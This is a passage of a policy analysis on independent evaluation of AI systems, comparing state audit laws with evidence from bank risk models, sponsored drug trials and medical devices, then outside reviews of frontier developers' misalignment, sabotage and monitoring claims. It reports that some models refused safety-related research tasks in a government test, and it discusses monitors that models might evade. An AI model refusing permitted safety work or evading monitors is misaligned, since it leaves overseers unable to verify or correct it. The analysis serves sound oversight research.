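American states have begun to regulate AI auditors. Several use the term "independent verification organisation" for a government-approved body that assesses AI systems. The table compares the states' laws with the accord and with the fund that Kalkar and colleagues proposed in November 2026. A dash marks a point that their survey of the laws does not resolve.

| Scheme | Who selects the tester | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who sees the report |
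|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | The company | The company, within broad terms | A committee of its board |
| California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Whoever wants an audit | Whoever commissions it | The parties, except where state law sets the test | — |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Apparently the developer | Apparently the developer | The law sets the subject, catastrophic risk | — |
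| Connecticut's pilot (HB 5222) | The state approves up to five organisations; companies volunteer | — | The state sets the risk standards | — |
| Pooled fund (proposal) | The fund's administrator | Companies, through compulsory fees | The evaluator's plan, with access requests checked by an oversight body | Company and oversight body in full; regulators or courts if needed; the public in summary |

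California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An organisation can earn the state's designation by demonstrating "expertise, independence, and documented methods", but developers don't have to use a designated organisation. The law could help careful buyers identify serious evaluators. On its own, it doesn't give officials any new test results, and a developer that expects a bad report can choose not to commission one.

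The companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it, according to CalMatters, and may not accept an audit if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not punish employees who blow the whistle, and the state can remove offenders from the registry. These rules are useful against obvious conflicts, but the audit fee itself presumably doesn't count as a forbidden interest, since otherwise nobody could pay for an audit, so auditors can still have a financial reason to keep the company as a client.

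Illinois has gone furthest by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit of catastrophic risks from 2028. Because the audit is compulsory, developers can't avoid bad findings by choosing not to look for them. The auditor must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but Kalkar and colleagues list no public body that designates auditors. If developers choose and pay the auditors, as vendors usually do with notified bodies under the EU's AI Act, the auditors' independence will depend heavily on how officials interpret "financially independent".

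Connecticut's pilot is voluntary for companies, but the state approves the evaluators and sets the standards they use. A company that passes can gain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This should attract volunteers, but it also gives companies more reason to seek out the most lenient approved evaluator. The state could prevent this by assigning evaluators at random, which would be easy to arrange with at most five organisations on the list.

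### A compulsory pool

The fund would reproduce much of what worked in Gujarat, because companies would pay for evaluators that someone else had picked. Kalkar and colleagues also propose banning evaluators from selling repairs or advice to the companies they assess. They model the fees partly on those that American drug companies pay for FDA reviews, where the applicant covers the cost but cannot choose a friendlier agency.

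Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a test plan. The administrator would reject technically inadequate bids and compare the rest on cost and the evaluators' past work. Gujarat instead paid auditors a flat fee, so none could win an audit by planning to do less work. An AI evaluator might win by cutting a red-team exercise from six weeks to three and submitting a plan that still looks technically adequate. The administrator could prevent this by fixing the attack budget in advance and letting evaluators compete on their methods and staff.

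The plan for checking evaluators also needs strengthening. The oversight body would inspect evaluators' work in a mixture of random, high-stakes and disputed cases, but a protected reserve would pay for repeat tests only after documented triggers, such as signs of risk or weak evidence. A lazy evaluator's report that found no problems might never set off a trigger. The Gujarat colleges chose which readings to repeat at random, so every auditor had to expect a visit. If the reserve paid to repeat one test in five at full effort, it would add about 20% to the cost of testing. Kalkar and colleagues already propose hiding practice cases in evaluators' routine work to measure their skill, and planted flaws could serve as those cases.

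The researchers would pay evaluators for reaching agreed milestones, with no bonus for accuracy. This makes sense for now because nobody can score the accuracy of a red-team report unless some flaws are known in advance. Evaluators who did poor work would still risk losing future assignments.

All four researchers belong to an organisation that promotes independent evaluation, so their field would benefit from a guaranteed source of money. A fund would also take time to build, because it needs legislation and most of the bodies that would run it do not exist. Illinois does not need to wait for one before its audits start in 2028. If its law allows, the state could pick each developer's auditor at random from a list of qualified firms, set a fee high enough for a serious attack, and have a second team repeat some of the audits without warning.

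## What happened when banks and medical manufacturers reported on themselves

Banks and medical manufacturers have reported on their own products for decades, so researchers can compare many of their reports with what happened later. Most of these records concern ordinary performance, such as how many borrowers defaulted or how many patients improved. Hardly any involve a tester trying to make a product fail, so the records are better evidence of how a vendor's interests affect its reports than of how well its staff can attack a product.

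### Default estimates that set a bank's own capital

From 2007, the Basel II rules let German banks use their own models to estimate the probability that a borrower would default within a year. A higher estimate meant the bank needed more capital, which is money from shareholders that absorbs losses. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) used loan records from 2008 to 2012 to study the 45 banks that adopted this approach.

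The banks moved to the new rules one portfolio at a time, because the supervisor had to approve each model first. During the transition, a bank reported default estimates both for loans where the estimate determined its capital requirement and for loans where it did not yet do so.

| | Estimate sets the capital requirement | Estimate does not set it yet |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
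| Actual default rate, depending on the year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks charged more for the loans they described as safer, which suggests that they knew more about the risk than their estimates conveyed. (Behn and colleagues had to infer the interest rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.)

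The two groups of loans went to different borrowers, so the researchers also looked at firms that borrowed from two banks in the same year. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default, but the estimate was 22% to 29% lower at the bank where it determined how much capital the bank had to hold. For a typical firm, that reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

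Banks with little capital to spare, and banks where lending made up more of the business, estimated lower risk than other banks did, even for the same firm in the same period. The errors therefore depended on how much a bank gained from them, which honest mistakes should not do. Lack of skill is a poor explanation too, because the models that determined capital set the overall level of risk too low even though they were better than the other models at telling which borrowers would default.

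Banks do not seem to have lowered their estimates for existing borrowers, which did not change significantly when a portfolio moved to the new rules. But by 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. They compare the pattern to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once something depends on it. They also discuss the possibility that banks first moved portfolios whose models happened to be optimistic, which would be a form of selective reporting.

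The bias remained even though the supervisor had examined and approved all these models and the banks had to validate them every year. The bias was weaker for the very few firms with a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because the supervisor could compare the bank's estimate with the rating.

### Several banks' estimates for one loan

American supervisors collect data on large loans that several banks share. *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) used these data to compare 15 banks' default estimates for the same loans between 2010 and 2013. On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median estimate for each loan, and another's were 69% above it.

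Banks with less capital gave lower default estimates. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower on average. A larger drop in the estimate, from 1.5% to 0.8%, reduces the capital a bank needs for an average loan in the sample by about a sixth.

Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, because a bank with little capital might be bolder than its peers and sincerely see less risk. They found that a bank's risk estimates tended to be lower when its capital was lower. The link was stronger for privately held borrowers, about which there is less public information to contradict a bank, and for loans that made up more of the bank's portfolio, where a low estimate saves more capital. The estimates of weakly capitalised banks also explained less of the interest rates they charged, which suggests that they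 set rates using information they had left out of their estimates. Their published article, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), reaches the same conclusions.

*Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found that nine large American banks often gave very different estimates for the same loan, but that only a few were systematically high or low. Much of the disagreement may be honest. Firestone and Rezende did not check the estimates against actual defaults, so the median bank could have been wrong as well.

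The German and American results conflict on one point. Behn and colleagues found the most understatement for safe borrowers, while Plosser and Santos found that capital mattered most for risky ones. Part of the conflict arises because the German study measured differences in percentages and the American one in percentage points, and a 25% cut in a default estimate is more points for a risky loan. Both teams explain their result by the same curve, which links default estimates to capital and is steepest for safe borrowers. Because that explanation fits either result, it is weak evidence of motive. Both teams also found a link between low estimates and scarce capital, which is more convincing evidence.

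### Trading forecasts that failed when capital was short

The daily trading forecasts that supervisors backtest offer a cleaner comparison. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) collected these forecasts for 16 large American, Canadian and European banks, along with the number of times losses exceeded them. Their main sample has 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013.

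A correct model of the kind these banks used should produce about 0.63 breaches per quarter. The banks averaged 0.54 over the whole period, but the average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. The banks had been too cautious in calm markets and not nearly cautious enough in the crisis. An official who checked only the overall average would have concluded that the forecasts were sound.

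The crisis was unexpected, so those averages alone do not prove that banks deliberately set their forecasts too low. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own usual record and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. They estimate that such a bank understated its trading risk by about 20%. Greater risk-taking should not produce this pattern, because a bank that takes more risk should also raise its forecast.

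The researchers then used the line between the backtest's green and amber zones, which a bank crosses with its fifth breach in a year. A bank that already expects to cross that line has less to lose from further breaches, although its model is probably not much worse than that of a bank just below the line. Banks that had four to eight breaches in the previous three quarters averaged 2.38 breaches in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks that had three or fewer. Among banks with two to seven breaches, the averages were 2.48 and 0.50.

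This comparison is clever, but only 24 observations were in the group above the line, so a few terrible quarters could account for much of the gap. A bank with many recent breaches may also have a model that fits the current market poorly. The result for falling capital is based on much more data.

Banks can understate trading risk without entering a false number. They choose how to simulate losses and how many years of past prices to use, and a bank that leaves out a turbulent year will forecast smaller losses. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* (Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova) found that banks with little equity chose less conservative methods. A vendor's red team can also make choices that are each defensible but together favour the vendor, so a regulator should ask what the result would have been under the main alternatives.

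### European loan models since 2017

Banks' default estimates now look better. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data*, analysed figures that EU banks sent to supervisors between 2017 and 2024. On average, the estimated default rate was 1.5 times the actual one. But at the least cautious tenth of banks, the estimate was about half the actual rate or less, and other banks' caution cannot cover those banks' losses.

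For loans to small and medium-sized companies, the share of lending with estimates that were too low depends on the statistical test. The share is 16.7% under the standard test, which assumes that borrowers default independently. But a recession pushes many borrowers into default at once, and one bad year often follows another, so a sound model will fail this test too often. After correcting for this, Casellina and colleagues put the share at about 3%. Raising the estimates that failed would reduce the banks' combined capital ratio by only 0.04 to 0.10 percentage points.

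According to the paper, better data and larger safety margins probably explain why banks' estimates have been too low less often in recent years. This is encouraging, but the estimates are supposed to be long-run averages, so a run of years with few defaults will make them look more cautious than they are. The paper appeared in a series published by the European Banking Authority, which helps write the rules for the banks' models, and one of the paper's stated aims is to help restore confidence in those models.

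Once every bank reports predicted and actual defaults in the same format, supervisors can easily run this kind of check from their desks and then send inspectors to the banks that fail it. AI vendors report no comparable data on predicted and actual attacks.

### Drug and device trials paid for by the manufacturer

Doctors rely heavily on clinical trials that manufacturers run or fund. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combines 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies. A risk ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in the industry-funded studies.

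| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 60% of independently funded studies favoured a product, a risk ratio of 1.27 would mean about 76% of industry-funded ones did. The harms figure comes from only four papers and is too uncertain to support any conclusion, although harms are closer to what adversarial testers look for.

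The reviewers checked whether poor methods could explain the gap. They found no difference between industry-funded and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Industry-funded studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the bias came from something standard quality checks do not measure. For example, a company can compare its drug with a weak rival or a poorly chosen dose and still run the trial itself flawlessly. Similarly, a red team can document its work perfectly even if the attack it tried was weak.

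Companies might get better results because they pay for trials of better products. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this objection by comparing psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid for the trial. For example, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's manufacturer, but in only one of three trials with other funding, according to ScienceBlog. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time, so this example is weak by itself, but the study makes the same comparison across many pairs of drugs.

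The trial characteristics that Oostrom could observe did not explain the difference, but publication bias was important. Trials that disappointed the sponsor were less likely to be published. Registering trials in advance may reduce publication bias, but it would not correct a biased choice of comparison, because a sponsor can still register a weak test.

Even partial outside funding may make a difference. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both rates are high partly because the trials are heavily cited, and doctors probably cite successful treatments more often than failed ones. The two groups may have tested different kinds of treatment.

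Sponsorship does not always inflate results. In animal experiments on statins, a class of drugs that lower cholesterol, studies without industry money found larger benefits, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. One plausible reason is that a company uses animal studies to decide whether to spend a fortune on human trials, so an exaggerated result would cost it money. Academics may have more to gain from a striking result. (Even so, 18 of 19 industry-funded studies drew favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 others.)

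The German banks' interest rates fit the same explanation, since banks lose money if they set a loan's rate too low. Both cases suggest that a vendor's evidence deserves more weight when the vendor used it to make a decision where a mistake would be expensive. A regulator could ask an AI developer for the internal test results its executives saw when deciding on a release, and compare them with the report the developer later submitted.

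### Outsiders test a sepsis alarm

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is easier to treat if doctors catch it early. In 2018 Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, released software that scores each patient's risk of developing it. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Researchers usually measure such models by the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. That chance is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

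Epic had reported values of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients and got 0.63. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. Results from other outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. One outside test would have been a poor guide to how the model worked elsewhere.

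In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest several reasons why Epic's results were better. The model counted antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, so it could score well by flagging patients whom doctors had already begun to treat. Epic had also defined sepsis using something other than patients' clinical signs. These are flaws in the test's design, and they could have improved Epic's results even if Epic reported every number accurately.

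In 2022, Epic released a second version that dealt with these criticisms. Wong and colleagues tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits in four American health systems.

| Version | Vendor's own results | Outside results at the four health systems |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| Second | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 |

This time the vendor's claim held up, and some hospitals got better results than Epic had promised. But the ranking score leaves out much of what a hospital needs to know. When the researchers set the second version to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The alarm threshold needed to reach 60% ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its nurses with alarms.

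The outsiders also followed Epic's recommendation to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if a standard blood count was not yet available, because early scores were unreliable. This excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The rule is sensible for measuring how well the model predicts, but doctors still have to find the excluded patients. If we count the excluded cases at Michigan as missed, the share caught falls from 60% to about 42%.

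Outside testing seems to have helped here, since the better model came after the criticisms. But in August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a wider survey published in JAMA Health Forum in 2025, covered 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common problems were errors in diagnosis or measurement. Recalls were concentrated among devices whose manufacturers had reported no clinical validation, meaning no test on data from real patients.

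That pattern suggests that clinical validation catches faults before sale, but careful manufacturers may both validate more and make fewer mistakes in the first place. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, because a manufacturer that monitors its product closely will find more faults to recall, and a faulty device that nobody monitors may never be recalled. The study compares devices with and without reported validation, so it doesn't show whether validation by outsiders works better than validation by the manufacturer.

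### The PIP breast implants

The French firm Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants around the world until March 2010, when French inspectors discovered that it had been filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. A court sentenced the firm's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

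PIP had an outside assessor throughout, the German company TÜV Rheinland. As PIP's notified body, it had approved the firm's quality system and made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It did not examine PIP's business records or have the implants tested. Mas told the police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the auditors, which the advance notice would have made easier.

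Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland and argued that invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. In February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty under the law then in force to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps to find out. The court left the conditions for claiming damages to national law, and Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017.

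French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned that ruling in 2015. France's highest civil court set aside the appeal decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, where the court of appeal found in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

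The 2017 ruling gave notified bodies an incentive to look less hard for problems, because their duty to investigate began only when they had evidence of one. EU law has since made unannounced audits compulsory. An AI evaluator could be in TÜV Rheinland's position if it reviews a developer's testing procedures but never attacks the model.

### The sham hip implant

In 2012, reporters from the medical journal BMJ and Britain's Daily Telegraph tested several notified bodies by posing as customers. They invented a company and a metal hip implant, and prepared a technical file for it. The design resembled a real implant that its manufacturer had withdrawn after it failed in too many patients. At least one notified body was prepared to approve the hip.

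Unusually among these cases, this was an adversarial test. The reporters knew the right answer in advance, so they could judge the assessors without waiting for anyone to get hurt. They did not choose the assessors at random, so we cannot estimate from the result how often European assessors would have accepted such a file. It does show that a manufacturer who shopped around could find one who would, and a dangerous product needs only one certificate to reach the market. Because the company had no factory, the exercise tested only how carefully the assessors read a file and how much they wanted the work.

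A regulator that used planted flaws to check AI evaluators could disguise the test by submitting the flawed model through a company that the evaluators would take for an ordinary customer.

### Fabricated data from outside laboratories

Device manufacturers often hire laboratories to run tests, such as checking whether a material irritates living tissue. In February 2024, the FDA warned manufacturers that it was receiving more unreliable data from such laboratories, many of them in China and India. Some of the data were fabricated or copied from other companies' applications. The FDA told manufacturers to check the laboratories they hired and verify the results themselves.

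In September 2024, the FDA sent warning letters to two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link Technology Testing and the Sanitation and Environmental Technology Institute of Soochow University. In May 2025, it announced that it would reject all study data from both until they had dealt with the problems. Manufacturers who had relied on the laboratories in good faith had to find new evidence for their products.

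These laboratories were separate companies from the manufacturers, but this did not make their work honest. A laboratory that invents a result saves the cost of the test and pleases its customer, who may never find out. Accreditation offers limited protection because a capable laboratory can still skip the test.

The FDA could recognise copied data because it receives applications from many companies, while each manufacturer saw only its own results. An AI regulator that collected full attack logs would have the same advantage. If two developers' reports contained the same failed attempts and the same replies from supposedly different models, the regulator would have good reason to ask whether the evaluator had run the second test.

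### Successes that leave no record

We can't use the number of known scandals to calculate how often in-house or outside testers fail, because fraud and recalls attract investigators while successful checks usually leave little public trace. If a notified body had asked for PIP's invoices in 2001 and refused a certificate, few people would have heard of the company. Similarly, when a bank validator persuades colleagues to raise a default estimate, the change won't appear in a court judgment.

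Direct comparisons are scarce too. The bank studies compare self-reports made under stronger and weaker incentives, but no outsider estimated the same risks. The drug trials come closer, but different sponsors usually recruited different patients. Epic's second model is one of the few cases here with figures from both the vendor and outsiders, but those figures come from different hospitals. None of these records compares a vendor's team with an independent team attacking the same version of a product on the same budget.

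## Outside reviews of frontier AI developers' safety reports

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, now let some outsiders check their safety claims, but "external evaluation" covers very different jobs. Suppose a developer reports that its model did 1,000 coding tasks without sabotaging any of them. One evaluator might read the report and judge whether 1,000 clean tasks support the developer's conclusion. Another might rerun the tasks, which could expose a miscount or a lucky run. A third might ignore those tasks and search for any situation in which the model does commit sabotage. Only this open-ended search can count as independent probing, and it is the most likely to find a failure that the developer never thought to test for.

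An outside review can change an official's estimate of risk even if the reviewer never attacks the system. In the earlier example, the risk of a serious flaw after a clean report was 4% if the test was strong and 26% if it was weak. If a reviewer shows that the developer ran the weak test, an official who had assumed the strong one should raise the estimate from 4% to 26%.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

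In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks its models had posed between February and July. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the known misalignment should do little harm, and that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. It adds that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of what remains.

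METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and call their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training.

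They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that the methods used would have detected a higher risk. The two judgements are compatible because a model's aims matter less if it can't yet carry out a catastrophic plan, so the overall risk can be low even when the evidence about those aims is poor. But this reassurance covers only the models of July 2026 and weakens as more capable models follow, whereas confidence in a safeguard might carry over.

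After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since a list of what its monitors miss would help people evade those monitors. Still, an official who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much. Jurkovic and colleagues could correct that impression without publishing the examples, which is one of the more useful things a reviewer can do.

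Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. Its feedback led METR to reword some passages and improve part of its methodology, but not to change any conclusions. Anthropic's own report had already listed as a limitation that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. If they do, the main reason METR gave for agreeing is also weaker.

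### How much a reviewer's agreement adds

In May, METR had reached a similarly split verdict on Anthropic's earlier claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The reviewers could find the counting error by reading the report, but they needed test results to decide whether the conclusion was true.

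METR had more access and found more to question in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). Anthropic shared a private version of the August report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research, the point at which a developer is supposed to become more careful.

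That review came out of a larger study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on it for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours, close to the time spent on the bounty work on Claude Fable 5, though METR spent its time on documents and data instead of jailbreaks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

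In all three reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's overall rating but criticised part of the case for it. The ratings may have been correct, but a reviewer that depends on a company's cooperation may also find it easier to dispute a survey than the overall rating. An official can't tell from the agreement alone which explanation is right, so the criticisms deserve more weight than the endorsements, because a reviewer trying to please Anthropic would have had no reason to write them.

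One evaluator can also compare companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, of what misaligned AI agents might do inside those companies. An evaluator who sees several firms' files can notice things that no single firm can, as the FDA did with copied laboratory data.

### Access, information and time

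How much an outside reviewer can find depends heavily on what the developer provides. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time. It proposes three levels of access and matches them to the standards for "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice.

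| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (black-box) | Send requests and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| 2 (gray-box) | Some internal signals, such as the probabilities of different words | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| 3 (white-box) | Full access, including retraining the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

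Even black-box access varies. Some evaluators are allowed to switch off the filters or use a version of the model trained not to refuse, while others get only the ordinary product. A regulator that reads "black-box access" in a report should ask which of these the evaluator had.

Information helps in a different way, because a developer's own results and methods can show outsiders what nobody has tested and whether a reported score came from the version on sale. Outsiders who begin by reading the developer's test plan may end up with the developer's blind spots, a drawback that Charnock and colleagues don't dwell on. They could avoid this by attacking the model for a week before reading the plan.

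Time is often the tightest limit on outside evaluators. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week with it. Other evaluators have had more than 20 working days, and some get no access before release. If a team spends two days of such a week making its software work with a new model, it has little time left for attacks and no chance to repeat a surprising result. A regulator could set a minimum number of days more easily than define adequate access.

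Developers have reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. An evaluator who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size, and one who works for several companies could carry know-how from one to another. Granting access also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think other industries have mostly solved these problems with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and records of who opened which file. Several of them work for organisations that favour more outside evaluation, but the measures they list are ordinary.

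### A government search for sabotage

AISI runs its own tests on models, sometimes before release. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed case of sabotage.

They did find that the early Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to take part in safety-related research. A refusal isn't sabotage, but it prevents the testers from seeing how the model would have done the work. If a model turned down 40 tasks in 100, a clean result would cover only the other 60, which might not include the most important ones. A company that hopes to use its models for safety research would also want to know about the refusals, and a test that recorded only "sabotage" or "no sabotage" would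 have missed them.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. The idea comes partly from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for this access. Evaluators have usually tested the finished model shortly before its release, but some of the worst risks could arise months earlier, when only the developer's staff are using it. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use, which nobody can test by prompting a model. Both points are sound, though Apollo does this work and stands to gain from more of it.

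Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to get this access. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI, or about 4,000 hours if they all work full time. They will look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control during training, tests and internal use.

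Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI gives each evaluator the access it thinks a particular assessment needs, whereas an employee can follow any lead. METR, for example, can set its own priorities, but only within a single large training run. Mowshowitz also thinks that the work of Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings, looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a regulator should still count it as part of the vendor's testing.

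The sharpest disagreement is over what evaluators may publish.

| Evaluator and company | What the company may remove | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic (older terms) | Any part, or the whole review | They stated the terms and that Anthropic had cut nothing |
| METR's November study, Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made cuts, and whether findings depended on them |
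| Apollo Research, OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How the cuts affect its conclusions |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's risk analysis under the new arrangement, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). But in METR's November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, so readers did not see it. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors, which is plausible for a study of how fast it does research. Deeper access gives evaluators more confidential information to leave out of their published reports.

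METR thought that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty. Apollo is further restricted because it can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the point or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, which is a good rule, though readers will learn only that something is missing.

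Regulators could require the full version of a report in confidence instead of relying on the public one. The European Commission can already request access to general-purpose models, including their source code, for its own evaluations. Without some such power, officials have little more information than the public.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

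METR takes no fee from Anthropic, so it avoids the financial pressure that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits, and its reviews are too critical to dismiss as favours to friends. The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator that relies on a company's goodwill for access could lose it by reporting a finding that angers the company. Giving evaluators desks at the company doesn't remove that risk. Legislators could do so by making access a legal duty.

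### Searches that only the vendor can run

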